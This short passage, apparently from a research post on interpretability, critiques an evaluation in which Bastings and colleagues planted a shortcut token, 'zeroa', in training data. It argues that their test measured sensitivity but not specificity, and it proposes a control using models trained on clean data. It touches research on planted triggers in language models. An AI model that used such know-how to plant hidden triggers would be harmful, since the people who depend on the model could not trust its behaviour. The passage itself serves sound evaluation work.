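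In terms of the hypothesis test, Bastings and colleagues' experiments measured something like sensitivity but not specificity. To measure specificity, they could score the same texts with the models that were trained on the original data and hadn't learned the shortcut. If "zeroa" still ranked highest, a high score for it would be weak evidence of reliance.
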